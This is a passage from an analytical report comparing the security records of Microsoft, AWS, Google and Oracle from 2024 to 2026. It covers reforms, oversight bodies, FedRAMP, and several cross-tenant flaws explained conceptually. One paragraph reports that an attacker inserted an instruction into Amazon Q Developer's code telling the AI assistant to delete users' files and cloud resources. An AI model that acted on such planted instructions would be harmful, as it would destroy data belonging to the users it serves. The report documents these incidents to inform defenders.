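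Still, the comparison has some value. The Board's members included experienced security officials, who could ask hard questions, and misleading them would have been as risky for AWS and Oracle as for Google. All three companies probably had the safeguards they described, but the Board had much less evidence that they used them everywhere or that the safeguards would have caught a thief.

Microsoft's own enterprise system and documentation show that it knew how to avoid its worst errors, so the case against it hardly depends on comparisons with its rivals. The judgement about its culture is also supported by evidence from other parts of the company, including Harris's account and the three months in 2022 when Microsoft left a powerful Synapse certificate working. A Microsoft customer in 2024 had good reason to expect similar lapses elsewhere in its cloud.

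The Board's findings are much less informative for customers of the other hyperscalers. The Board addressed most of its technical advice to every provider, since any that signs tokens centrally could lose a key. It found each safeguard at one or more providers, but that does not mean any provider had them all, so some of Microsoft's rivals probably had gaps too. But the Board did not examine how Google, AWS or Oracle choose between security and new products, so it neither cleared nor faulted them. For an owner choosing a custodian in 2024, the report was a fair reason to prefer Google or AWS to Microsoft for protecting login keys, but a much weaker reason to trust either with something extremely valuable.

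## 2024 to 2026: Microsoft's reforms and the weakening of outside checks

Microsoft (2023) announced its own reform programme, the Secure Future Initiative, on November 2, 2023, before the Board reported and a few weeks before Russian intelligence guessed the password to the old test account. The Board's report added urgency to the reforms. In May 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees that if they had to choose between security and another priority, they should "do security". Microsoft has since reported a lot of progress, but over the same period the US government dismissed the Board and shrank the offices that could have checked Microsoft's claims.

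### Reforms aimed at the two break-ins

Many of the changes address the failures that let the Chinese and Russian groups in. Since September 2024, Microsoft has kept its signing keys in hardware modules and rotated them automatically. It has also been moving the software that signs tokens into confidential virtual machines, which keep data encrypted even while the processor is working on it. Microsoft reported in April 2025 that it had moved the consumer signing service. By November 2025, it had also moved about 95 percent of the machines that sign tokens for business accounts, according to its *Secure Future Initiative what's new*. The move should protect a key from someone who controls the host computer, but not from an intruder inside the signing service.

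In 2022 Microsoft's mail developers left out a check that would have rejected the forged tokens. Microsoft now wants all its services to check tokens with the same standard software. That software covered 73 percent of the business tokens issued for Microsoft's own applications in September 2024, TechTarget reported, and more than 94 percent by November 2025. Even a small remainder matters, because the spies needed only one mail system with a missing check. The percentages are based on tokens rather than services, so a rarely used service with a weak check would barely affect them.

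Microsoft is vaguer about two other safeguards on the Board's list. It reports "high coverage for critical tokens" in checking tokens against its own records, but gives no number. It has also divided up "many key types" so that each key covers less, but does not say how many customers one key still covers.

The Russian hackers got in through a forgotten test tenant and an old application with too many permissions. By November 2025 Microsoft had retired another 560,000 unused or aged tenants, and by July 2026 it had removed 1.4 million unused applications. Microsoft also said in July that phishing-resistant logins protected 99.97 percent of its user-device combinations. Its own office systems no longer use AD FS, the login software Andrew Harris had warned about.

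Microsoft's policy is now to keep security logs for at least two years. In November 2025 six of its seven main categories of log met the minimum, and 72 percent of its services recorded events in the standard format. Microsoft had no record of the key theft, so keeping logs for two years is a big improvement, though even that might have been too short in that case.

Brad Smith told Congress in June 2024 that the programme would also tie part of senior executives' pay to their security work.

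By its own count, Microsoft still has much of the work to finish. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) listed five of 28 objectives as nearly complete and 12 as having made significant progress. In July 2026 Microsoft reported that three had reached their target, three were close and 12 had made significant progress. If the list still had 28 objectives, ten were further behind. The modest results make the reports more believable, since a company that wanted only to impress would probably have declared more of the work finished.

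### What an outsider can check

| Reform | Microsoft's latest figure | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Protected signing systems | About 95% of machines that sign business tokens (November 2025) | Nothing directly |
| Key rotation | Automatic | When the published keys change |
| Standard token checks | More than 94% of business tokens (November 2025) | Whether a particular service accepts a bad token |
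| Removal of old tenants and applications | 560,000 more tenants (November 2025); 1.4 million applications (July 2026) | Nothing directly |
| Log retention | Six of seven main categories (November 2025) | Only the logs that customers receive |
| Publication of cloud flaws | 53 that needed no customer action (January to November 2025) | The published entries, but not what is missing |
| Executive pay | Part depends on security | What Microsoft discloses to shareholders |

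Key rotation is the easiest of these reforms to verify. Wiz identified the stolen key in 2023 by comparing archived copies of Microsoft's public key lists, and anyone can use the same method to see whether an old key has stayed on a list too long. The lists do not show where Microsoft keeps the private keys or who can use them.

Microsoft's publication of flaws, which the Board had asked for, helps outsiders. Between January and November 2025 the company published 1,096 entries in the CVE catalogue, including 53 for cloud flaws that customers did not have to fix. Outsiders cannot tell how many others it found but did not publish.

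Customers have to take Microsoft's word for most of the remaining claims or wait for researchers to test its systems from outside. In 2025 and 2026, researchers still found flaws that put every customer at risk.

### A new security chief

In February 2026 Nadella replaced Charlie Bell, the executive vice president who had run Microsoft's security organisation since 2021. Bell stayed on as an engineer without a team to manage. His successor, Hayete Gallot, came from Google Cloud, where she had been president of customer experience.

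Uren (2026), in *Microsoft Forgoes Its Secure Future*, took this as a sign that the company now cared more about selling security products than about making its products secure. In his announcement, Nadella praised Gallot's part in building two of Microsoft's biggest franchises and her work on sales strategy, and mentioned growing numbers of security customers. He did not ask staff to support securing Microsoft itself. Uren also argued that Microsoft had put security first only under government pressure, and that this pressure had now gone.

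The announcement alone is weak evidence, because Gallot had worked in security before and chief executives often write about sales when they announce appointments. Microsoft's July 2026 report provides evidence to the contrary. More objectives had reached their target, and more than 99 percent of full-time employees had completed mandatory security training. But those figures come from Microsoft, and five months after the change they may mostly reflect work that began under Bell.

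Uren's argument about pressure is stronger. *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) credits the Board's report with prompting Nadella's order to put security first. Jeff Greene led the White House team that drafted the Board's founding order and later joined the Board, so he has an interest in its reputation, but the timing supports him. Microsoft had announced its reforms six months before Nadella's order, but made them its first priority only after the Board's public rebuke.

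### The Board after January 2025

Benjamine Huffman, the acting homeland security secretary, dismissed the Board's members in January 2025. He ended the memberships of several advisory committees in the same memo, citing "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. The Board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into American telecommunications companies, and never finished the investigation.

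It had completed three reviews, which covered the stolen Microsoft key, a flaw in the widely used software Log4j, and a hacking group called Lapsus$. None dealt with SolarWinds.

In May 2025, four senators asked the department to bring back the Board (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025). By September, the administration had not appointed any members, though it had not revoked the order that created the Board. In November 2026, members of both parties proposed a law to create a review board for cyber and AI (DiMolfetta, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, 2026). The old Board was probably still empty then, since they would have had less reason to propose a new one if it had been working.

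Greene would bring the Board back with changes. He would give it limited power to compel evidence, because the next company may cooperate less than Microsoft did. He would also separate it from CISA, because during the response to Salt Typhoon, victims worried that whatever they told CISA in an emergency would end up with the Board. A review board can do some harm if it makes companies less willing to ask for help.

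CISA does not appear to have started the yearly public check of providers' safeguards that the Board recommended. CISA and NIST did release the draft guide to protecting tokens, and took comments until the end of January 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, NIST Release Draft Report on Identity Token Cyberthreats for Public Comment*. The guide sets out what providers should do, but customers cannot use it to check whether Microsoft or Google complies. CISA also has fewer people for such work. It had cut its staff by nearly a third and was trying to hire again in November 2026, according to Starks (2026), in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*.

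### FedRAMP and GCC High

One official check on cloud providers that did continue was FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for the US government. The Obama administration created it so that agencies would not each have to vet the same product. In March 2026 ProPublica described how FedRAMP came to approve GCC High, a version of Microsoft's office software for sensitive government data. The account draws on internal memos, emails and meeting minutes, and on interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

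The Justice Department did its own review of GCC High, approved it in early 2020 and soon began using it. FedRAMP started its review that April. It asked Microsoft for diagrams showing how data moved between servers and where it was encrypted, because an intruder can read data wherever it travels unencrypted. Microsoft said making the diagrams for every service was too hard, so the reviewers suggested starting with Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service.

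Months later Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that did not show where it encrypted and decrypted the data. FedRAMP gave Microsoft a template, but the resulting diagrams still lacked the detail FedRAMP wanted, which reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely provided. Microsoft had built its cloud partly on decades-old software, and two people who had worked on such services said that even Microsoft's own engineers struggled to map the cloud.

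In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 long technical sessions, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the process and told Microsoft it would have to start again. The White House had told Conrad it would support him if he stood firm. FedRAMP had approved GCC, the cheaper version of Microsoft's government cloud, and by that October the Chinese group had read officials' mail there.

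At a meeting that December, the Justice Department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, took Microsoft's side and criticised FedRAMP's work. Rogers had approved GCC High for the department and would have had to answer for it after a serious breach. Microsoft hired her in 2025 and says there was "absolutely no connection" between the hiring and her decisions.

A new director restarted the review in 2024 with a new team. The team got through two of GCC High's many services, Exchange Online and Teams, and found basic problems in how Microsoft scanned for flaws and how quickly it fixed them. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway on December 26, 2024. The team explained in its summary that a refusal would affect several agencies that already used GCC High. FedRAMP attached conditions to the approval and,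 in a cover report, warned of unknown risks.

Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided "comprehensive documentation", fixed problems where possible and met the conditions of the approval. It said it had never received the team's harshest findings. John Bergin, who dealt with FedRAMP for Microsoft, conceded that something was always missing from the diagrams, but blamed FedRAMP for having no standard for them.

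That complaint is fair for the early years, but the second team put the diagrams aside and reached much the same conclusion from other evidence. Although missing documents do not prove that GCC High is unsafe, one reviewer told the Justice Department that the team had found a problem each time it managed to see inside one of Microsoft's "black boxes".

### Assessors paid by the company they assess

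Before FedRAMP reviews a service, an outside firm is supposed to assess it independently. The cloud provider chooses and pays that firm. Microsoft used Coalfire and then Kratos. A former reviewer said that in 2020 both firms told FedRAMP privately that it was "difficult to impossible" to get enough information from Microsoft for a proper assessment. Kratos nevertheless recommended GCC High.

Kratos denies that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet, and says Microsoft supplied all the required diagrams. Coalfire did not answer ProPublica's questions. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, said the payments create no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards.

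FedRAMP itself had acted as if there were a conflict, encouraging assessors to share in confidence any criticism they would not put in an official report. This helped its own reviewers, but an agency that read only the official assessment would not have seen those criticisms.

### Support engineers in China

In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft used engineers based in China to maintain Defense Department cloud systems, although Pentagon rules barred foreigners from its most sensitive data. Microsoft had not told the department. Microsoft had the same arrangement for GCC High, and the Justice Department barred non-citizens from helping to maintain its systems unless it granted a waiver.

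Microsoft acknowledged that the security plan it gave the Justice Department did not mention foreign engineers, but said it had told department officials about them before 2020. A Justice Department employee said officials learned of the arrangement from ProPublica. Microsoft described the work as "tightly monitored", then stopped using China-based engineers on government systems. ProPublica did not report that any of these engineers had misused their access. The Pentagon opened an investigation, and its officials said the practice could have compromised national security.

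Justice Department officials learned from a news story who maintained GCC High, even though the system had gone through an assessment by a paid firm, a review by their own department and nearly five years at FedRAMP. Who maintains a system is one of the simplest things to ask a custodian, and the answer requires no encryption diagrams.

### What an approval is worth

An approval is informative only if the examiner would have refused a bad service. Suppose half of all services are sound and an examiner approves all of those. If the examiner also rejects 90 percent of the unsound ones, about ten of every 11 approved services will be sound. If it rejects only 10 percent, about ten of every 19 will be, and a customer learns almost nothing from the approval. By December 2024 FedRAMP was close to the second case in its review of GCC High, because its reviewers believed they could not refuse approval.

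FedRAMP had more power to refuse the product in April 2020, when fewer agencies depended on it. Its rules let agencies use a service during the review, so every month of delay made a refusal more expensive. Microsoft therefore had little to fear from a slow review, although it complained about the delay and wanted the approval for its marketing. An examiner can still set a date for customers to leave a widely used service, as browser makers did with Symantec, but moving whole departments off their mail system would take much longer and cost far more than replacing a website's certificate.

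A customer can learn more from the conditions and warnings attached to an approval than from the approval itself. In its cover report on GCC High, FedRAMP told agencies to study the package carefully and take their questions to Microsoft. Few agencies have the staff to do that properly. FedRAMP can't do much of it for them, because it has roughly two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. The General Services Administration now describes its role as "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough", but to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves, though much of that information comes from the provider and the firms it pays.

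## 2025 and 2026: flaws that reached every customer, and one that attackers used

FedRAMP's reviewers depended on what Microsoft chose to show them, but outside researchers can test parts of its cloud. In July 2025, twenty months into Microsoft's reform programme, a researcher found that he could become an administrator of almost any organisation on Entra ID, Microsoft's login system for businesses. A year later Wiz described a way to open every database in Cosmos DB. Microsoft fixed both flaws and found no sign that anyone else had used them. In November 2026 attackers exploited a third flaw before Microsoft knew about it.

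### An administrator in almost any tenant

Security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found the Entra ID flaw, CVE-2025-55241, while preparing for two hacking conferences. He explains in *One Token to rule them all* that the flaw began with undocumented "actor tokens" that Microsoft's services use among themselves.

When Exchange, the mail system, needs information from another Microsoft service on behalf of a user, it obtains an actor token, which Entra ID signs, and wraps it in a second token that names the user. The second token is unsigned, so anyone with an actor token could name any user in it for the next 24 hours. Actor tokens bypassed the customer's rules on who could log in and from where, and nobody could cancel one early. Mollema could get an actor token because an administrator could add a credential to Exchange's identity in their own tenant.

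So far, this only let him impersonate users in a tenant he already controlled. The second mistake was in Azure AD Graph, an old interface for reading and changing an organisation's users, groups and permissions. Mollema changed the tenant number on the unsigned wrapper to that of another test tenant. He expected a refusal but got an error saying that the user did not exist there. The interface had accepted the token without checking which tenant it came from. When he entered the number of a real user in that tenant, he got the data.

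An attacker would have needed the victim's tenant number, which is public, and the number of any user in that tenant. Microsoft assigned user numbers in sequence, so a program could guess a valid one within minutes or hours. The attacker could then look up the tenant's administrators and impersonate one of them. A top-level administrator can create accounts and grant permissions, and so can gain access to the organisation's mail, files and Azure systems.

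Guest accounts offered an even faster route. When an organisation invites an outsider into its tenant, it stores the number that identifies the guest in their home tenant. An attacker could use these numbers to get from each tenant into several others. Mollema, who tried the individual steps only in his own tenants, estimated that an attacker could have gathered within minutes what they needed to enter most of the world's tenants. Microsoft's own tenant would probably have been among the first, because many customers have its consultants as guests. The attack probably could not have crossed from the public cloud into Microsoft's separate national clouds, which have their own signing keys.

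Victims would have had little chance of noticing. Requesting actor tokens left no logs, and neither did reading data through the old interface, so an attacker could have copied personal details, security policies and recovery keys for encrypted laptops undetected. Changes usually left an entry in the victim's log, but under the name of a real administrator. The entry oddly paired the administrator's address with the name of a Microsoft product, such as Exchange. Mollema published a search that customers could use to find such entries, though it would miss an attacker who had only read data.

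Mollema reported the flaw on July 14, 2025, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide on July 17. On August 6, Microsoft stopped customers from obtaining actor tokens for the old interface in this way. It published the CVE entry on September 4, and Mollema described the attack on September 17. Microsoft found no abuse in its internal records. This is less reassuring than AWS's search of Glue's complete logs because the tokens left so little record of their use, though Microsoft may have had records that its customers lacked.

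As with the stolen consumer key in 2023, a Microsoft service checked that a token's signature was genuine, but not whether the token had authority over the account it named. Keeping signing keys in hardware and rotating them could not have helped this time, because Entra ID had signed Mollema's actor token. Moving every service to the same token-checking software was the reform that mattered, because one old interface with a missing check was enough to endanger almost every customer. In July 2025 Microsoft wrote about removing such practices from its systems, but Mollema complained that the company had not said how many services still used actor tokens.

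### Azure Automation and API Connections

Two other Azure flaws from 2025 are less well documented. In May Microsoft published CVE-2025-29827, a faulty permission check in Azure Automation, which runs customers' routine administrative scripts. Microsoft gave it a severity of 9.9 out of 10 but did not state in its one-line description whether an attacker could reach other tenants. The second flaw did let attackers reach other tenants. It was in API Connections, which hold the credentials that customers' automated workflows use to reach services such as Salesforce. Many customers' connections shared one gateway, and someone with editing rights to a single connection could use an undocumented function to send a request that reached other customers' connections. The UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) warned that this could expose databases and key vaults in other tenants. Microsoft blocked the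 patterns of text that the attack relied on. Such repairs are fragile, and Pahima had bypassed two similar blocks in Azure Synapse in 2022.

### CosmosEscape

Avrahami and Maman (2026), in *CosmosEscape*, describe how they and their colleagues at Wiz got from an ordinary database query to a key for all of Cosmos DB:

1. Cosmos DB accepts queries in several languages. One of them, Gremlin, suits data about relationships, such as who knows whom. An unusual error message suggested that Microsoft had written its own Gremlin engine. The engine turned each query into program code and ran it under restrictions.
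2. The restrictions did not fully account for reflection, a feature that lets a running program find and use other parts of the software. Through queries to their own database, the researchers used it to read and write files, and eventually to run any command they liked.
3. Their commands ran on the DB Gateway, a service that handled many customers' queries on shared machines. These machines did not store the customers' databases, but the gateway could open each database with its primary key.
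4. To get those primary keys, the gateway used a signing key, which the researchers could reach with credentials they found on the machines. The signing key worked for every account, in every region. They named it the Cosmos Master Key.
5. The master key also opened the Config Store, a directory of all the accounts in a region. An attacker could search it for a particular organisation, then use the master key to fetch the primary keys to that organisation's databases.

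The master key worked through addresses that anyone on the internet could reach, so an attacker who had copied it would not have needed to break into the gateway again.

Customers who had closed their databases to the public internet were also at risk, because the gateway enforced that restriction and an attacker who controlled the gateway could ignore it. Microsoft's own Entra ID, Teams and Copilot also store data in Cosmos DB, and Wiz considered their databases potentially accessible.

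Microsoft has since eliminated the master key and added further protections. Its investigation found no sign that anyone except the researchers had exploited the flaw, and customers did not have to do anything.

### What Microsoft had learned since ChaosDB

Five years earlier, in ChaosDB, Wiz had used a notebook in the same product to reach the primary keys of several thousand customers. The new flaw was in a query engine and exposed every account.

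Microsoft had made the notebooks safer after 2021, but the Gremlin engine also turned customers' instructions into code, which Microsoft ran on machines that served many customers. Restrictions like Microsoft's had failed in other Gremlin software, which is partly why the researchers examined this engine. Microsoft should have expected that someone would eventually get past its restrictions too.

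The more serious failure was leaving a key to everyone's data where a machine that ran customers' code could get it. ChaosDB, Azurescape and SynLapse had all shown the danger, and by mid-2022 Microsoft had redesigned Synapse so that a break-in would expose only one customer. It had not done the same for Cosmos DB, although the gateway needed only the keys of the customers whose queries it was running. Microsoft eliminated the master key after Wiz found it, so the service evidently could work without one.

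Customers did not have to replace their primary keys this time, as thousands had to in 2021. But eliminating the master key would not by itself cancel a primary key that someone had already fetched with it, so the advice to customers depended on Microsoft's investigation being right.

### An AI vulnerability researcher

Avrahami and Maman used an early version of Atlas, Wiz's AI system for finding vulnerabilities. They describe the work as their own, so it is unclear which steps Atlas contributed. CosmosEscape is therefore weaker evidence of what AI can do alone than Dinaburg's virtual machine experiment.

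The work does seem well suited to AI, however. Outsiders usually cannot read a cloud service's source code, so they have to send it strange requests, study the error messages, and test what each credential they find gives access to. An AI agent can do this for hours, for an attacker as well as for Wiz. Providers have a large advantage because they can give an AI system the source code and a full map of their credentials. An internal search for keys that work across all tenants might have found the Cosmos Master Key before Wiz did.

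### The API Management thefts

Many companies let other programs use their software through interfaces called APIs. Azure API Management is a gateway that checks who is calling these APIs and passes each request to the right system. It often holds the passwords for those systems, so an attacker who breaks into the gateway may be able to enter many of them too.

The main events took less than three weeks, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *Norway says hackers exploited Microsoft security flaw to attack energy firms*, and The Hacker News' *CISA Warns of 3 Critical PingIDM and Azure API Management Flaws* (2026):

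- On Tuesday, November 17, 2026, the energy company Equinor, one of Europe's largest gas suppliers, detected an attack.
- On November 18 the electricity company Skagerak Energi disclosed a separate attack. Microsoft says it discovered the API Management flaw that day.
- On November 19 Microsoft closed the flaw.
- On November 20 Equinor fully contained its attack. Norway's National Security Authority (NSM) announced that the country's energy sector had been the first to discover the flaw.
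- On November 21 Microsoft published instructions for replacing credentials, without explicitly acknowledging the flaw.
- On December 4 CISA added the flaw, by then listed as CVE-2026-139934, to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use. It gave federal agencies until December 7 to act.

As in 2023, a customer noticed the problem before Microsoft did. NSM said Equinor played a key role in identifying it and alerting the authorities, so Microsoft probably learned of it from Norway. Microsoft then fixed the flaw within a day, much faster than it had shut out the attackers using the stolen signing key.

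The known damage was modest. The attack on Equinor disrupted some internal services but not oil and gas production, and the company found no sign that anyone had stolen or altered data. Skagerak Energi also found no sign that the attackers had obtained information. NSM said the flaw had affected organisations in several sectors, in Norway and abroad, but it did not know who the attackers were or how widely they had used the flaw. Microsoft did not disclose how many customers the flaw might have exposed.

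According to *Azure API Management vulnerability exploited to steal customers' secrets* (Zorz, 2026), the attackers could have taken customers' stored settings, called named values, which can contain passwords. They could also have taken the secrets that connect the gateway to login systems, the subscription keys that callers use, and tokens for managing the gateway itself. Microsoft told customers that an unauthorised party "may" have accessed this data.

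### Why the fix was not enough

Closing the flaw did not cancel stolen passwords. An attacker who had copied the password to a company's customer database could still log in directly, without using API Management. Only the company could stop this, by replacing the password.

KBY Technologies' *Azure API Management CVE-2026-139934 Added to CISA’s Exploited List* (2026) summarises the order that Microsoft recommends for replacing passwords. The customer creates a new password in the system that issued the old one, enters it in API Management, tests that everything works, and then cancels the old password. Changing only the entry in API Management leaves the old password valid in the system behind it. Some passwords are also hard to find, because developers have written them into the gateway's rules instead of storing them as named values.

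NSM advised all API Management users to assume that attackers had their secrets and to replace all of them. It also told them to check which software version their gateway was running and to contact Microsoft if that version did not include the fix. Microsoft said that it had fixed the flaw itself and that customers had nothing to install, but the version check let customers confirm this without relying on Microsoft's word.

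On November 24 Microsoft sent customers a further notice explaining how to tell whether they had been exposed, according to *Microsoft fixes an actively exploited vulnerability in Azure API Management*, a bulletin from the Czech academic network CESNET. The public CVE entry did not appear until December 4, 15 days after the fix. Many companies use tools that search their systems for flaws by CVE number, and those tools could not find this one until the entry was published. The delay is hard to justify because customers needed to act urgently.

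### The dispute over customers' settings

In its first notice, Microsoft wrote that the flaw could allow unauthorised access "if the service was not configured according to documented security best practices". It said the flaw mainly affected customers who had not connected the gateway to a private network, as Microsoft recommended, or who had stored secrets in API Management instead of Azure Key Vault. Only the older "Classic" versions of the service had the flaw.

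According to CISA, the flaw was incorrect authorisation, meaning that the service let people do things they had no permission to do. Someone who had not logged in could send a specially written request and perform an administrator's tasks, including managing secrets. A customer's settings probably affected how much an attacker could take, but customers had not created the flaw and could not fix it.

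In its December advisory, Microsoft told exposed customers to replace the Key Vault secrets that their gateway used, as well as those stored in API Management. So following the recommendation to use Key Vault was not enough to keep a customer's secrets safe.

Microsoft's systems did not work as designed, unlike AWS's in the Capital One theft. Stricter settings would have been only a second line of defence. Microsoft can reasonably recommend them, but putting them at the centre of its explanation is misleading.

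Researchers had had similar disputes over API Management before. The security company Binary Security found that users with permission only to view a gateway's settings could take full control of it through outdated versions of the management interface, BeyondMachines reported. Microsoft added a switch to disable the old versions, but CyberMaterial noted that the switch was off by default.

Another problem affected the websites where outside developers register to use a company's APIs. *CVE-2025-66390* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, explains that the underlying system still accepted registrations after a company turned them off on its website. An attacker could start registering with one tenant, then redirect the request to another that had turned registration off. Microsoft replied that this did not cross a security boundary.

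The security company Praetorian, which appears to have studied the same problem, was told it was "By design". Praetorian found 25,379 of these websites and estimated that 97.9 percent still accepted registrations. Only 51 had removed the vulnerable login method. When almost every customer has the same weak setting, the provider's default is a more likely cause than customer carelessness. Nobody has shown that either of these earlier problems led to the November attacks, but customers had good reason to be wary of the service's defaults.

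### Was it a cross-tenant flaw?

In a typical cross-tenant attack, such as CosmosEscape, the attacker starts as one customer and breaks through to another. According to Microsoft and CISA, the API Management attacker needed no account and sent requests over the network straight to the victim's gateway. Under the official severity rating, which CESNET reproduces, the direct harm was also confined to the vulnerable service. The API Management flaw was therefore probably not cross-tenant in the strict sense, though a fuller technical explanation could change that.

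The difference hardly matters to the victims, because the faulty check was in software that Microsoft ran, it exposed many separate customers, and only Microsoft could fix it. The attack was in one way easier than those on Cosmos DB or Entra ID, because the attacker did not have to be a Microsoft customer.

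## How the records of AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle compare

Microsoft accounts for most of the serious cases since 2021, including the API Management thefts. This is probably both because its cloud is weaker than its rivals' and because more attackers and researchers are looking at it. Even allowing for the extra attention, Microsoft's record is worse than those of AWS and Google, but there isn't enough evidence to rank AWS against Google. Researchers have studied Oracle too little to rank its engineering, though the company handled a theft in 2025 badly.

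### What the public catalogue shows

The most complete public list is *The Open Cloud Vulnerability & Security Issue Database*, which aims to include every publicly known flaw in cloud providers' systems, even those without a CVE number. Two Wiz researchers and the security engineer Scott Piper launched it in June 2022, according to TechTarget's *Wiz launches open database to track cloud vulnerabilities*. Anyone can propose an entry, with public references and an estimate of the flaw's severity.

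The blogger cirriustech counted the entries for the three largest providers, counting each entry once for every provider whose platform it affects. The newest entry dates from August 2023, so the counts omit everything since, including the Entra ID flaw and CosmosEscape.

| Entries, to August 2023 | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66 | 46 | 23 |
| Critical | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| High | 10 | 11 | 4 |
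| Medium, low or unrated | 53 | 25 | 19 |
| Involving cross-tenant access | 3 | 9 | 2 |

AWS has the most entries, but 30 of its 66 have a low rating. One low-rated entry in the catalogue is only a complaint about how a provider changes its standard permission rules. The catalogue grew out of Piper's own earlier list, and Piper was best known for work on AWS, which may explain some of the minor AWS entries. Azure has the most critical flaws and the most cross-tenant ones. (cirriustech names only nine of the ten critical Azure flaws.)

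The row on cross-tenant flaws is the most useful for an owner choosing a custodian, because customers can do the least about them. Studies of customers' own mistakes disagree on how the providers rank. Security Today's *1 in 3 Easily Exploitable Vulnerabilities Found on Cloud Assets* (2025) reports weaknesses in 38 percent of the assets customers kept on Google Cloud, 27 percent on Azure and 15 percent on AWS. Figures from the Cloud Security Alliance show nearly the reverse, with Google Cloud customers having the fewest misconfigurations in four of six categories and AWS customers having the most in five. Neither result is strong evidence of how well the providers protect their own systems.

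### Oracle's stolen login data

In March 2025 someone using the name rose87168 offered to sell data from Oracle's cloud login servers. The seller claimed to have six million records, including security keys and encrypted passwords, according to TechRadar's *Oracle says "obsolete servers" hacked, denies cloud breach*. Oracle told customers, "There has been no breach of Oracle Cloud." It also said the published credentials were not for Oracle Cloud and that no Oracle Cloud customer had lost any data, according to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal (2025).

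Within weeks, Oracle staff told some clients that an attacker had entered a "legacy environment" and taken login data. They said nobody had used the system for eight years, so the old credentials posed little risk. But the stolen data included logins from as recently as 2024, according to *Oracle tells clients of second recent hack, log-in data stolen* (Singh, 2025). Techzine reported that the seller also published records from 2025, and that several customers confirmed to the news site BleepingComputer that samples of their data were genuine. A system unused since 2017 should not have contained data from 2024 or 2025.

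Oracle could deny the breach because it had two clouds with similar names, and the current one was Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI). SecurityWeek reported that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont believed the attacker had entered the older one, which Oracle had renamed Oracle Classic. Oracle later wrote to customers that a hacker had published user names from "two obsolete servers that were never a part of OCI". Computing's *Oracle still denying confirmed data breach* called this technically true. But a customer who read the March statement would have had no reason to change any passwords.

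The letter also said that the hacker had obtained no usable passwords, because the servers stored them encrypted or hashed. Hashing scrambles a password in a way that nobody can directly reverse. But a thief with the hash can hash millions of likely passwords and look for a match, so weak passwords may still be at risk.

The intruder had reportedly put malicious software on the servers as early as January 2025, and Oracle did not discover it until late February. According to TechRadar's *Oracle quietly confirms public cloud data breach, customer data stolen*, the intruder is suspected of getting in through a flaw in Oracle's own login software. Oracle had released a fix for that flaw in January 2022, so if the suspicion is right, it left its own servers without the fix for three years.

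Oracle had not publicly explained the theft when the government published guidance on April 16 for organisations that might be affected (CISA, 2025). CISA described the scope of the theft as "unconfirmed". It was most concerned about credentials that developers had written into scripts and applications, because these are hard to find and can give an intruder access for a long time. In March, Oracle had also told some healthcare customers about a separate hack.

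### AWS in 2025 and 2026

Amazon Athena lets customers search their stored data with queries in the database language SQL. In August 2026 researchers at Act Security found that it would show them queries other customers had just run. Athena's query engine keeps a table of recent queries, which is harmless on a private system, but Athena's customers share machines. AWS had blocked any query that mentioned the table's catalogue, "system", but Athena accepted the word when the researchers entered it in a separate settings field.

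Of the 2,794 rows the researchers retrieved, 2,590 belonged to other accounts, and some were almost an hour old. The table did not contain query results, but the text of a query can include an email address, a patient number or a whole new customer record. Each row also named the account that had sent the query. To avoid reading other people's data, the researchers had Athena count patterns in the text and return only the totals. AWS blocked the method within two days of their report and completed the fix worldwide in four. Act Security's write-up does not mention any search for earlier misuse.

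A real attacker had tampered with an AWS product a year earlier. AWS kept the code for one version of Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant for programmers, in a public repository. In July 2025 an outsider exploited a badly configured build system to add an instruction telling the assistant to delete users' files and cloud resources. AWS then distributed the altered code in an official release. A mistake in the attacker's code stopped it from running, and AWS said no customers were harmed. The public learned of the attack about six days later from the news site 404 Media.

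In August 2025 Wiz found a related weakness in several other AWS repositories. Their build system was supposed to run only code submitted by approved accounts on GitHub, where AWS publishes the code. But it accepted any account whose ID number contained an approved number. GitHub assigns these numbers in order, so Wiz waited for a suitable one and registered an account with it. Wiz then took control of the repository for a JavaScript toolkit that AWS's own management website uses. An attacker who planted code there might have reached very many AWS customers. AWS fixed the weakness within two days and said that nobody else had exploited it.

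Firecracker, the program that runs AWS Lambda's virtual machines, had a memory flaw that became public in April 2026. According to the vulnerability catalogue GCVE, someone with full control of a virtual machine could crash Firecracker and might be able to run code on the host. In September, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported two flaws in an AWS toolkit for building AI agents. The flaws could let attackers run commands in an agent's sandbox and reach AWS credentials.

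An attack on AWS customers in October 2026 does not belong in AWS's record, though it could easily be listed there, because the intruder used access that the customers themselves had granted. Customers of Qubole, a software company, had given its AWS account access to theirs. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) reports that someone obtained credentials for Qubole's account, used them to enter several customers' accounts, and copied secrets and stored data.

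### Google in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 attackers copied data from a database that Google kept with Salesforce, a company that sells online software for managing sales contacts. Google attributed the theft to a group it calls UNC6040. The group phones employees, pretends to be their IT department, and persuades them to connect a malicious application to their company's Salesforce account. Google published a warning about these calls on June 4, and in August added a note saying that it had been a victim too.

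The database held contact details and noton small and medium-sized businesses. Google said most of the information was already public and that it had cut off the attackers after a short time. Google was a Salesforce customer, and the theft did not affect Google's own cloud. But it shows that security keys, which had protected Google's staff from phishing since 2017, do not stop an employee from approving a harmful application on a genuine website.

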